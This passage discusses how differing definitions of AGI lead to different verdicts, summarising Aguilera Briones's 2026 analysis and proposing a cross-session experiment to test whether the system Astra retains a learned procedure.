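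People can reach such different verdicts from the same evidence partly because they define AGI differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, the claim succeeded only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions, and there wasn't enough evidence about work to judge it by economic definitions. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, so another researcher might rate some of them differently. But the claim has an obvious flaw: it uses the well-educated adult from Hendrycks's definition but requires AI to match that adult at only some things.

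A simple experiment would narrow the disagreement about Astra. A researcher could teach it an unfamiliar procedure, then start a new session the next day and ask it to carry the procedure out. If it succeeded only by looking up notes it had saved, Burnell and colleagues could count the notes as part of the system, as long as the people in the comparison group could take notes too. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes another workaround.
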